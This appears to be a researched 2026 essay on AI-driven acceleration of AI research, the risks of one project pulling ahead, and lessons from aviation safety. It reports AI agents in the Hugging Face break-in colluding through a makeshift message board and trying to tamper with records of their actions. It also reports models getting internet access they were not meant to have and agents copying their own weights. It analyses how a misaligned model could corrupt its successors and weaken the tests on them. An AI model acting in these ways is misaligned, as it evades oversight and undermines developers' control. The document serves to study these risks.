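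Epoch's test compared the agents with a published success, which is a harsh standard because most human attempts to invent a training technique don't produce one either. The test also covered only one discovery.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues report that the original authors rejected the agents' results on two more research questions from the experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio discusses. AI also fell short on more ordinary work when Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

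These failures are compatible with Anthropic's 97%. Its nine agents worked on a problem that Anthropic had picked, and choosing a problem that agents can make progress on is a large part of research. METR similarly reported from inside the company that AI couldn't yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

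### A warning threshold at twofold

Anthropic's safety rules include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses it if it sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI doing AI research is a plausible cause. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on whether its models have become dangerous in this way, and METR has reviewed these reports.

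In May 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied heavily on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

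Anthropic's August report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. Brinsa reports that the private version was more equivocal, with a central estimate just below twofold, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup from one of the company's leading indicators.

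In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

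Anthropic's public wording was accurate but not very informative, since nobody can measure the acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The threshold is also stricter than it sounds. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may include a slow period, while Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained rate. A twofold acceleration by METR's measure could therefore be less than twofold by Anthropic's.

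### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration. Twenty researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most interviewees expected coding assistants to turn gradually into independent AI developers, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

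Those 25 researchers weren't a random sample. The interviewers invited 182 people, seeking out those who had written about self-improvement and finding some of the others through a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how these researchers reason than of what the whole field believes.

Recent forecasts are mostly short:

| Who and when | Forecast | What it assumes |
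|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic, May 2026 | 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 | A personal judgement |
| Benjamin Todd, November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and AI is plausibly close to doing all of it by the end of that year | Anthropic's automation figures keep rising on trend |
| Leading AI companies, as Pistillo and colleagues report | AI develops its successors with no people involved in 2027 or 2028 | The companies' own plans succeed |
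| Ajeya Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, as a "naive extrapolation" | Each gain in speed produces further gains |

Futu, an investment platform, reported Clark's forecast, and Mowshowitz quotes Todd's. The companies and their co-founders know more than outsiders, but they are also raising money on the promise of rapid progress.

Extrapolations like Todd's depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The share of the work that Claude led rose from about 1% to 26% in six months. If it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 90% in December 2027. But new technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and an S-curve of this kind through the same two points passes 90% by February 2027. On either path, the last few percent could take much longer if they include judging which questions are worth asking.

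Some well-informed forecasters have recently been too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. These underestimates are a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously, but not to believe Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive.

### After the first doubling

METR found that Anthropic's gains got larger, and that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. This counts against the sceptics' view that AI is an ordinary technology, because an ordinary technology's gains shouldn't keep getting larger without a matching increase in compute. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

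But an explosion requires the gains to keep growing, and they have clearly grown only once. If Anthropic's progress stays at twice the old rate, the next three years would bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the rate instead doubles every year, to 4, 8 and 16 times the old rate, they would bring 28 years' worth. If each further increase is half the size of the one before (2.5, 2.75 and 2.875 times), they would bring about eight years' worth. All three paths fit the record up to October 2026.

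Which path Anthropic is on depends on how much progress additional research effort produces and how soon experiments run short of compute. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the feedback loop was still too weak to sustain itself. A loop of that strength could double the pace of progress and still fade without more chips and staff.

A second clear acceleration, without faster growth in compute or hiring, would be much stronger evidence of an explosion than the first. It would also count against nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can make a late switch to a new kind of training only once. If the rate stays near double through 2027 while Claude does more and more of the work, it will seem much more likely that, as sceptics argue, new ideas are getting harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

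That evidence may be slow to arrive. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these abilities are also getting harder to measure, and that Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model will complicate the trend. Even with a year of scores, METR could only narrow its estimate of the acceleration to between 1.5 and 2.8 times. If the pace did rise to four times the old rate and confirming it took six months, those months would bring as much progress as two years at the old rate.

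## Whether one accelerating project could endanger everyone

Fast progress inside one company harms nobody by itself. Before it can endanger people who have never used the company's products, something has to carry the danger to them. Between them, Ord and Chan and colleagues describe four ways this could happen:

- A small lead over competitors becomes so large that nobody can catch up.
- An AI with bad goals corrupts the successors it helps to build.
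- AI speeds up new threats more than it speeds up the defences against them.
- Whoever controls the leading AI escapes the limits that states, companies and branches of government normally place on one another.

Neither paper tests any of these, and each needs several things to be true at once.

### From four months ahead to forty

Suppose two projects improve at the same rate, and one is four months ahead. The leader reaches a level at which AI does the project's research, and progress there immediately becomes ten times as fast. The follower needs another four months to reach that level, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as it would in 40 months at today's pace.

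OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, 37 months later. The follower would be like a company that has just built GPT-4 while its competitor has something slightly better than GPT-5.5. If each year's worth of progress makes software six times as efficient, the leader would get nearly 400 times as much out of each chip as the follower, up from 1.8 times before the speed-up.

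The follower then speeds up too. From that point it stays four months behind by the calendar and 40 months behind in capability.

| What happens once the leader reaches the level | Follower reaches it after | Leader's lead by then, in months of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing speeds up | 4 months | 4 |
| The leader's pace doubles at once | 4 months | 8 |
| The leader's pace rises gradually and becomes tenfold after 18 months | 4 months | 4.5 |
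| The leader's pace becomes tenfold at once | 4 months | 40 |
| The same, but the follower can copy each of the leader's models a month late | 1 month | 10 |
| The same, but a tenth of the leader's progress leaks | 2 months | 20 |
| The same, but half of the leader's progress leaks | 20 days | 7 |

Small leaks matter a lot because the leader is discovering things ten times as fast as the follower. If the follower learns only a tenth of the leader's discoveries, its pace doubles. This estimate may be too high, since it assumes that the follower can use what it learns immediately, has enough chips to do so, and hadn't already discovered the same things.

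In the gradual case, where returns to research effort are 1.5, the lead barely grows at first, but the leader is 22 months' worth of progress ahead by the time its pace has risen tenfold. If the pace then stops rising, the lead reaches 40 months' worth when the follower gets to the same point. A gradual speed-up therefore still produces the large lead, but about a year and a half later, which is a long time for a company to keep secrets.

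### A basement or an economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) debate whether explosive growth would stay inside one project. Their book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collects blog posts they wrote in 2008 and a public debate from 2011. "Foom" is their word for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, agreed with Yudkowsky that machines would eventually do most of the thinking, but they disagreed about how this would happen.

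Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team finds a few deep insights and builds an AI that can improve itself and then overtakes the rest of the world. He guessed that about ten such insights were missing. Hanson thought this scenario had a small chance of happening and was glad that somebody was working on it. He expected growth to spread across an economy in which many projects bought, sold and copied one another's improvements.

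Hanson illustrated his concern with an imaginary company called UberTool. It makes tools that help its staff make better tools, and keeps the best ones to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

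Hanson also thought that being first had become less decisive over time. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and the other half from their neighbours copying them. The regions that industrialised first gained a great deal, but they still needed other people to trade with. Hanson attributed this change to information becoming much harder to keep secret.

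Yudkowsky answered that improvements to an AI would be hard to share, because different projects used different designs. A change to one program's code might be useless in another, and a human brain couldn't adopt it. He also thought Engelbart's loop had been too weak, because growth stays local only if what a project produces quickly improves whatever produces it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast the AI would have to improve for the argument to hold. Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as taking about a week, but Yudkowsky said that an explosion lasting two years would be enough. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

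*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, concludes that Hanson did a little better, although several commenters disagree, particularly about how easily AI systems can share what they have learned. Developers can sometimes combine two models by averaging their weights, which Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to expect, but this generally works only if both models began from the same partly trained model. Separately trained language models learn from each other mainly by training on each other's answers.

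So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected than as Yudkowsky did. Large companies, rather than small teams, built today's models, using huge numbers of chips and many separate improvements. But Yudkowsky was right to expect general systems that do many jobs, instead of a market of specialised ones that are competent only in combination. Hanson's strongest argument, that a tiny project was unlikely to out-innovate the rest of the world, has also weakened, because the leading AI companies are no longer tiny.

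### How close the followers are

In spring 2026, Epoch AI gave three companies' released models nearly equal scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index: 158 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 157 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 156 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The uncertainty range for each score is more than ten points wide, so the order means very little. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the same index, though Hong found that Fable did clearly better on real work from Epoch's staff. A company can therefore have a useful lead despite a tie on benchmarks, but that lead would be far shorter than 40 months.

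Open-weight models, which anyone can download, aren't far behind either. Epoch found that from January to May 2026 the best ones trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 152, which Google had passed five months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after Kimi K2.6.

The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts it at six to seven months for breaking into and defending computers. *How far behind are open models* also warns that public benchmarks may understate the lag by almost half, so a measured lag of four months could be nearly eight. At a tenfold pace, eight months would bring 80 months' worth of progress.

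Falling prices also spread capabilities. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running a model to reach a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a job that cost $1,000 would cost between about $1 and $110 a year later. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of the best models within a year.

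No project had a decisive lead in 2026, but that is limited evidence about whether one could pull ahead once AI was rapidly improving itself. Companies were still selling most of their best models, so competitors could study them. A company whose AI was rapidly improving its own research would have a strong reason to keep the newest version to itself. If the leader speeds up, followers must also shorten their lag to keep the gap in capability from growing. Epoch put the lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so there is no sign that it is shrinking. If it stays at four months while the leader starts improving ten times as fast, the gap in capability becomes ten times as large.

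### How a flaw could outlive the model

Ord warns that self-improvement could let one misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what people want) deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it. Several things have to go wrong for this to happen.

1. A model that helps build its successor has a goal its developers don't want.
2. It has a reason to influence the successor, and some idea of how to do it.
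3. It can change the training data, the code or the tests without anyone noticing.
4. The change survives the rest of the successor's training.
5. The successor behaves in the same way when its turn comes.

Salib's argument about AI that fears its own successors makes the second condition harder to meet, because an AI may not know how to give another system its goals. But sabotage doesn't always require that knowledge. An AI that can't make its successor care about bending metal might still be able to weaken the test that would reveal the successor's other faults.

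The fifth condition most affects the size of the danger. Suppose developers have an 80% chance of catching the tampering in each generation, and each check is independent. The chance that it survives five generations is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose the models help with the checking. If tampering gets past the first check, the corrupted successor helps with the next one, and each later check misses the tampering 90% of the time. The chance of surviving five generations rises to 0.2 × 0.9⁴, or about 1 in 8, even though the first check is just as good.

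Chan and colleagues think that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find such problems. They add that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. Their main example is the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents separate tests, which they were supposed to complete without contacting one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, worked together, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

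That shows that agents can cooperate when their developers expect them to work alone, and that they may interfere with the evidence people need to check them. Both would help an AI that wanted to influence training, though neither this nor any published case shows an AI corrupting a successor. Scribner also reports that traits can spread accidentally through training data, which wouldn't require an AI to plan anything.

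Developers have some good defences. They can have an older model they trust examine the new one, use a competitor's model as a second inspector, or train on data that no suspect model has touched. These all take time, which a company racing to keep a four-month lead will be reluctant to spend. AI could also speed up safety research, as Chan and colleagues point out, but that helps only if people can tell whether the AI doing the research is honest.

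A corrupted line of models endangers the whole world only if it spreads beyond the company. The company could spread it by selling the models to hundreds of millions of people, and competitors could spread it by training their own models on those models' answers. A follower that catches up by copying the leader may therefore copy the leader's hidden flaw too, a drawback that the lead example leaves out.

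### Threats that arrive before defences

AI could help both attackers and defenders, so a speed-up doesn't automatically favour either. The danger comes when the attacker's work is mostly thinking, which AI speeds up, and the defender's is mostly physical. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each person.

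Suppose it takes a year to design a dangerous virus, two months to design a vaccine, and ten months to make enough vaccine and give it to everyone. If AI makes all design ten times as fast, designing the virus takes about five weeks, but designing, making and giving everyone the vaccine still takes just over ten months.

This example understates the defenders' chances in one respect, because attackers have slow steps too. They need a laboratory, materials and people with practical skill, and their first designs may fail. Defenders can also prepare before they know which virus is coming, with better masks, cleaner indoor air and factories on standby. The threat requires somebody who wants to cause a pandemic, an AI that helps them, and a lack of those preparations.

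Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to be more evenly matched in computer security, where both sides can work at the speed of AI. In practice, people slow the defenders down here too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users. Firefox's developers had already published the corrected code, which revealed where the weakness was. The model did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

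The delay between closed and open models can help defenders. If the best closed models can find a flaw six months before a freely available model can, software companies have six months to fix it. If AI progress sped up tenfold, they would still have six months, but would face five years' worth of new attacking ability at the old pace. A project could therefore endanger people even if its developers meant no harm and it did not stay ahead, because attackers need only get its abilities before defenders have used them.

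### Leads and the limits on power

A country or company is easier to restrain if others can match it. Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion would let one of them out-think the rest. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberattacks. People with secret access to a powerful AI might use it to persuade or manipulate key officials. Over the longer term, a government that automated its work would depend less on officials and soldiers who could refuse an order.

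A technical lead can become lasting control only if it applies to something that matters in a conflict, its owners are willing to use it, and their opponents can't respond in time. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can still retaliate against one with much better software, unless the software can find or disable the submarines. An enemy can also bomb data centres, which are large, fixed buildings that need a constant supply of electricity.

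The closest historical case is mildly reassuring. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, longer than 40 months, and it didn't take over the world. Soviet spies shortened the monopoly by stealing the design. But the Americans had few bombs at first, and they couldn't use the bombs to invent better ones. It is also unwise to rely on every future leader showing the same restraint.

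Limits on power inside a country may be more fragile than those between countries. A president who wants to ignore the courts has to find enough people to carry out illegal orders, and an obedient AI could do some of their jobs. The AI would only have to be capable enough and obey the wrong person, so the danger exists even without a runaway intelligence explosion or a lead over foreign competitors.

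The fear of losing could cause harm before anyone has a decisive advantage. If a government believes its rival is about to become unbeatable, it may attack first, even if the belief is false.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to explain why two sides might both take a risk that harms them. Suppose starting recursive self-improvement is worth 1 unit to the side that starts it but does an expected d units of damage to each side. If only one side starts, it gets 1 − d. If both start and the risks add up, each gets 1 − 2d.

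When d is 0.75, each side does better by starting, whatever the other does. So both start and each loses half a unit, although neither would have lost anything if both had held off. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it arises whenever d is between 0.5 and 1. If d is below 0.5, both sides gain even when both start, and if d is above 1, even a side that cares only about itself does better by not starting.

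However, the risks from two projects may not add together. If this kind of AI is either always disastrous or never disastrous, a second project adds no danger beyond what the first has already created. If d is 1.5, neither side would start alone. But once one side has started, the other loses 1.5 units by staying out and only 0.5 by joining in. Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable, where one has little reason not to light candles once the other has.

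The sums leave out everyone who isn't a player in the game. A country with no AI company gets none of the benefit in either version and still bears the damage. This is the clearest sense in which one project can endanger everyone, but it depends on d being large, an assumption that the game can't prove.

### Getting from software to the physical world

Conitzer describes three levels that AI might reach if its self-improvement accelerates. At the lowest level, AI becomes far better at digital work, such as breaking into computers and proving theorems, but affects the physical world only through existing connections. At the next level, it runs factories and robots, and perhaps builds new factories itself. At the highest level, people can't understand what it is doing or why, much as a dog can't judge whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer doubts that anyone has thought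 carefully about which level to expect.

The best argument for a slow effect is that more thinking can't speed up many physical processes. Anthropic's essay on self-improvement, which Conitzer quotes, points out that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Chan and colleagues also concede that even an AI better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, special materials need supply chains, and regulators have to give permission. AI might also become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman at anything else.

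Robots don't remove the delay. Suppose an AI controls one factory whose robots can build another in a year, and each new factory can do the same. The number of factories doubles every year, so reaching a thousand takes ten years. A brilliant design might shorten each doubling to a month and the total to ten months, but people or machines would still have to mine the metal and generate the electricity.

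However, an AI can affect the physical world through networked infrastructure and hired people, without building its own factories. Conitzer adds that people might build a device from an AI's plans without understanding what it does. A very capable AI could also need fewer experiments than human scientists, because it would choose them better and learn more from each.

Both arguments are persuasive, and they apply to different kinds of harm. Destroying things usually takes much less control than replacing them. An AI at Conitzer's lowest level could cause blackouts or help somebody make a virus, and either might kill enormous numbers of people. But it would still depend on people afterwards, and permanent rule over the physical world would probably take years of visible construction.

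### A firm with a much better aircraft

If the project made aircraft instead, its lead would probably stay about the same length. A faster airliner doesn't help engineers design the next one ten times as fast. Competitors could buy one and take it apart, and the firm would have to build more factories before it could supply the whole world, which would give others time to respond. The firm might still become a monopoly and charge airlines more for planes.

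Of the routes to danger, the corruption of successors differs most between self-improving AI and a tool such as an aircraft. Engineers can carry a design fault from one aircraft into the next, but the aircraft doesn't try to keep the fault or take part in inspections, so the fault doesn't make the next model's inspectors worse at their jobs.

AI and aircraft differ less in the threats they pose and the limits on the power they give, because a much better aircraft can also be a weapon. Germany put the first jet fighter, the Me 262, into combat in 1944. It was about 150 kilometres an hour faster than the best Allied fighters, and the Allies had nothing to match it in large numbers. Germany still lost the war, because it was short of fuel, trained pilots and reliable engines. A state with as large a lead in AI would face fewer such shortages, since one trained model can do the work of many experts,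 but it would still need chips, electricity and people willing to keep both running.

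## Whether society can learn from AI failures as it did from air crashes

Aircraft crash far less often than they used to because investigators found out why earlier ones had crashed, and engineers and regulators fixed other aircraft before they crashed for the same reasons. LeCun expects AI to become safe in a similar way. But this method works only under certain conditions, and AI meets some of them much better than others.

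### How flying became safe

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 how likely an airline passenger was to be killed on a flight.

| Period | Chance of death per flight |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

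The risk halved about every nine years. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight of them were fatal, killing 394 people on board, according to Cyprus Mail's *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (2026). Single years are a poor guide to the trend because one or two large crashes can account for most of the deaths, as they did in 2025.

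A regulator has to certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. The Comet, the first jet airliner, was certified, but two of them broke up in mid-air in early 1954. Investigators put a Comet's cabin in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal tore from fatigue. Engineers have designed against that kind of fatigue ever since. David Warren, an Australian scientist who had worked on the Comet mystery, proposed a crash-proof flight recorder to give later investigators more evidence.

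Under international rules dating from 1951, the purpose of an air crash investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Many countries have an agency separate from the regulator investigate crashes, since the regulator may be partly at fault. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, so other crews can learn from near misses. Regulators can ground an entire type of aircraft if it seems unsafe.

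### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, so they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

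On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Divers found the flight data recorder within three days. Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the fault, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people, for a total of 346. China grounded the type the next day, and nearly every other country had done so within three days of the crash.

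The MAX had made roughly half a million flights by then, so its fatal accident rate was about 4 per million flights, nearly 20 times the rate for all airlines in 2025. The 387 aircraft in service were making about 8,600 flights a week. If both rates had continued, one would have crashed about every seven months. The American grounding lasted 20 months, so it may have prevented about three crashes. Two crashes are too few to give a precise rate, but the grounding clearly saved lives.

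Much of the system had failed before that. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and Boeing later admitted that two employees had misled the regulator about MCAS. The first crash revealed the fault but didn't prevent the second. Even so, regulators could ground every copy of the design because they knew where all 387 aircraft were. Boeing then changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to push the nose down only once each time it detected a problem.

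Learning from accidents in this way requires four things:

- People have to survive the failure.
- Investigators have to be able to find the cause.
- There has to be enough time to apply the lesson before the next failure.
- Somebody has to be able to fix or withdraw every copy.

The CrowdStrike outage met all four, which is why it ended as an expensive nuisance.

### Surviving the failure

In 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests at several companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in July, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. No deaths from these incidents have come to light. In aviation they would count as serious near misses, which let people learn with little harm done.

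The companies did learn from these failures. OpenAI concluded that an isolated computing environment alone can't contain a highly capable model, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It now monitors all internal use of models with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that its most capable models now train without live internet access, and that its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. According to eWeek, the new monitoring requires about 20% more compute during development, which is a lot to devote to safety in a competitive industry.

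OpenAI had also learned from a less dramatic failure, much as aviation learns from near misses. When some of its staff tried a model trained to work on problems for a long time, they saw kinds of misbehaviour that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

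But the lessons didn't immediately prevent similar failures. About two months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The two incidents may have had different technical causes, but in both a model got onto the internet when it shouldn't have.

The failures may also have been mild largely because the systems were too weak to do worse, and that protection would weaken with each new generation. METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, but they credited the models' limited abilities more than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). A record of small accidents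 doesn't conflict with Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about a first failure that nobody survives, because we can learn little from those accidents about how a much stronger system would fail.

### Finding the cause

AI investigators have some advantages over crash investigators. A harness can record everything an agent reads, writes and does. Researchers can also run the same weights in the same situation thousands of times, while crash investigators cannot repeat a crash. Outside investigators can also work quickly. Chan and colleagues cite METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face agents, which was published in August, the month after the break-in.

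But those agents had tried to tamper with their own transcripts, a problem aviation has rarely had. In one possible exception, American investigators suspected that the captain of a SilkAir flight in 1997 switched off the recorders before deliberately crashing, but an Indonesian investigation did not determine the cause. If AI systems get better at hiding what they did, transcripts will become less useful as the failures get more serious.

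It is also easier to find out how an agent escaped than why it tried. Engineers could read the MCAS software and see that it relied on one sensor, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Developers often have to change the training and test whether the behaviour stops. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies should have to write a structured argument, backed by evidence, before continuing a major training run. It accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

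Some AI failures go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for part of Anthropic's traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Unlike an air crash, this kind of failure is easy to miss because the models seem to work normally without the filters.

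Outsiders may not learn what investigators find, either. Anthropic could veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has no veto over an official crash report. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

Anthropic heavily redacted METR's later study, saying the details could help other developers go faster. That reason is partly self-serving, but the difficulty is real, and aviation mostly avoids it. An AI company that publishes exactly how its research works may help competitors build more dangerous AI, whereas Boeing can help its competitors build safer aircraft by publishing what went wrong with a sensor. A government inspector who can read everything and keep secrets would solve part of this problem, but other companies would still need a way to learn the safety lessons.

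### Time before the next failure

The second MAX crash came 132 days after the first, before Boeing had finished its repair. Full investigations take longer. Countries are supposed to publish a final report within a year if they can, and AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* says the airlines' association worries about delays. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, Anthropic would make about as much progress during a one-year investigation of an AI accident as it used to make in two years.

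AI companies can change software in hours, so speed alone needn't prevent learning. The harder problem is that a lesson about one AI model may not apply to the next, which may fail differently. Every Boeing 737 MAX had the same flaw, so what investigators learned from one crash applied to the whole fleet. If AI abilities grow in small steps, people may see a weak version of each danger before the strong one, but a large jump could skip the weak version.

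Governments are slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

### Withdrawing every copy

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it faster than any regulator can ground an aircraft. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all the models running on the company's research computers. Once somebody decides to stop a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. If the system breaks down, the models stop too.

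The 35 seconds start with the decision, so they don't include the time it takes to notice that something is wrong. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) describes, as background to the system, an alert that did not lead to the expected stop. The system also can't stop copies running on somebody else's computers. But Air and colleagues' self-copying agents needed about 54 minutes for each hop, so if OpenAI noticed an attempt within half an hour, it could probably stop it before the first copy was made.

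None of this helps with open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. The Boeing 737 MAX had been carrying passengers for nearly 22 months when regulators grounded it. If a dangerous ability in a closed model took as long to discover, and open models stayed about four months behind closed ones, people could have been downloading models with a similar ability for about 18 months before the discovery.

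An open model may not share a closed model's flaw, and outsiders can study open weights and find problems that the developer missed. But once somebody finds a serious problem, nobody can withdraw every copy of the model the way a regulator can ground a fleet of aircraft. Early testing therefore matters much more for open models than for hosted ones.

### How companies treat copying and self-improvement

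Companies used to give self-replication more weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated signs that a model could survive and copy itself as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that test with thresholds focused on AI research. OpenAI moved self-replication to a list of research topics in April 2025 but kept self-improvement among the abilities that trigger safeguards.

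OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers self-improvement under loss of control but has no separate category for self-replication. The highest of its three loss-of-control tiers includes a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which comes close to describing a rogue replicator. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement.

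This change is reasonable for a company that keeps its weights private, since a model that can do advanced AI research is probably more dangerous than one that can only install itself on a server. But the models that have copied their own weights in experiments were open models, some small enough to run on a single chip. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for their own models don't cover these open models.

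Rules about self-improvement have a different weakness, which is that a company can judge its own models. Anthropic decided whether its July models had crossed its threshold for speeding up research, and METR doubted its judgement. Aviation regulators also argue about evidence, but a manufacturer doesn't decide whether its own aircraft is airworthy.

OpenAI announced its first pause in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new safeguards to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's rules had committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It is encouraging that a written threshold made a company stop some of its work.

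The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI decided when to resume, whereas Boeing had to wait 20 months for the FAA's permission. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the rules that had led to the pause, most of which dated from 2023. Rules written before anyone had seen these systems probably needed rewriting, but a company that can change its own rules can also weaken them.

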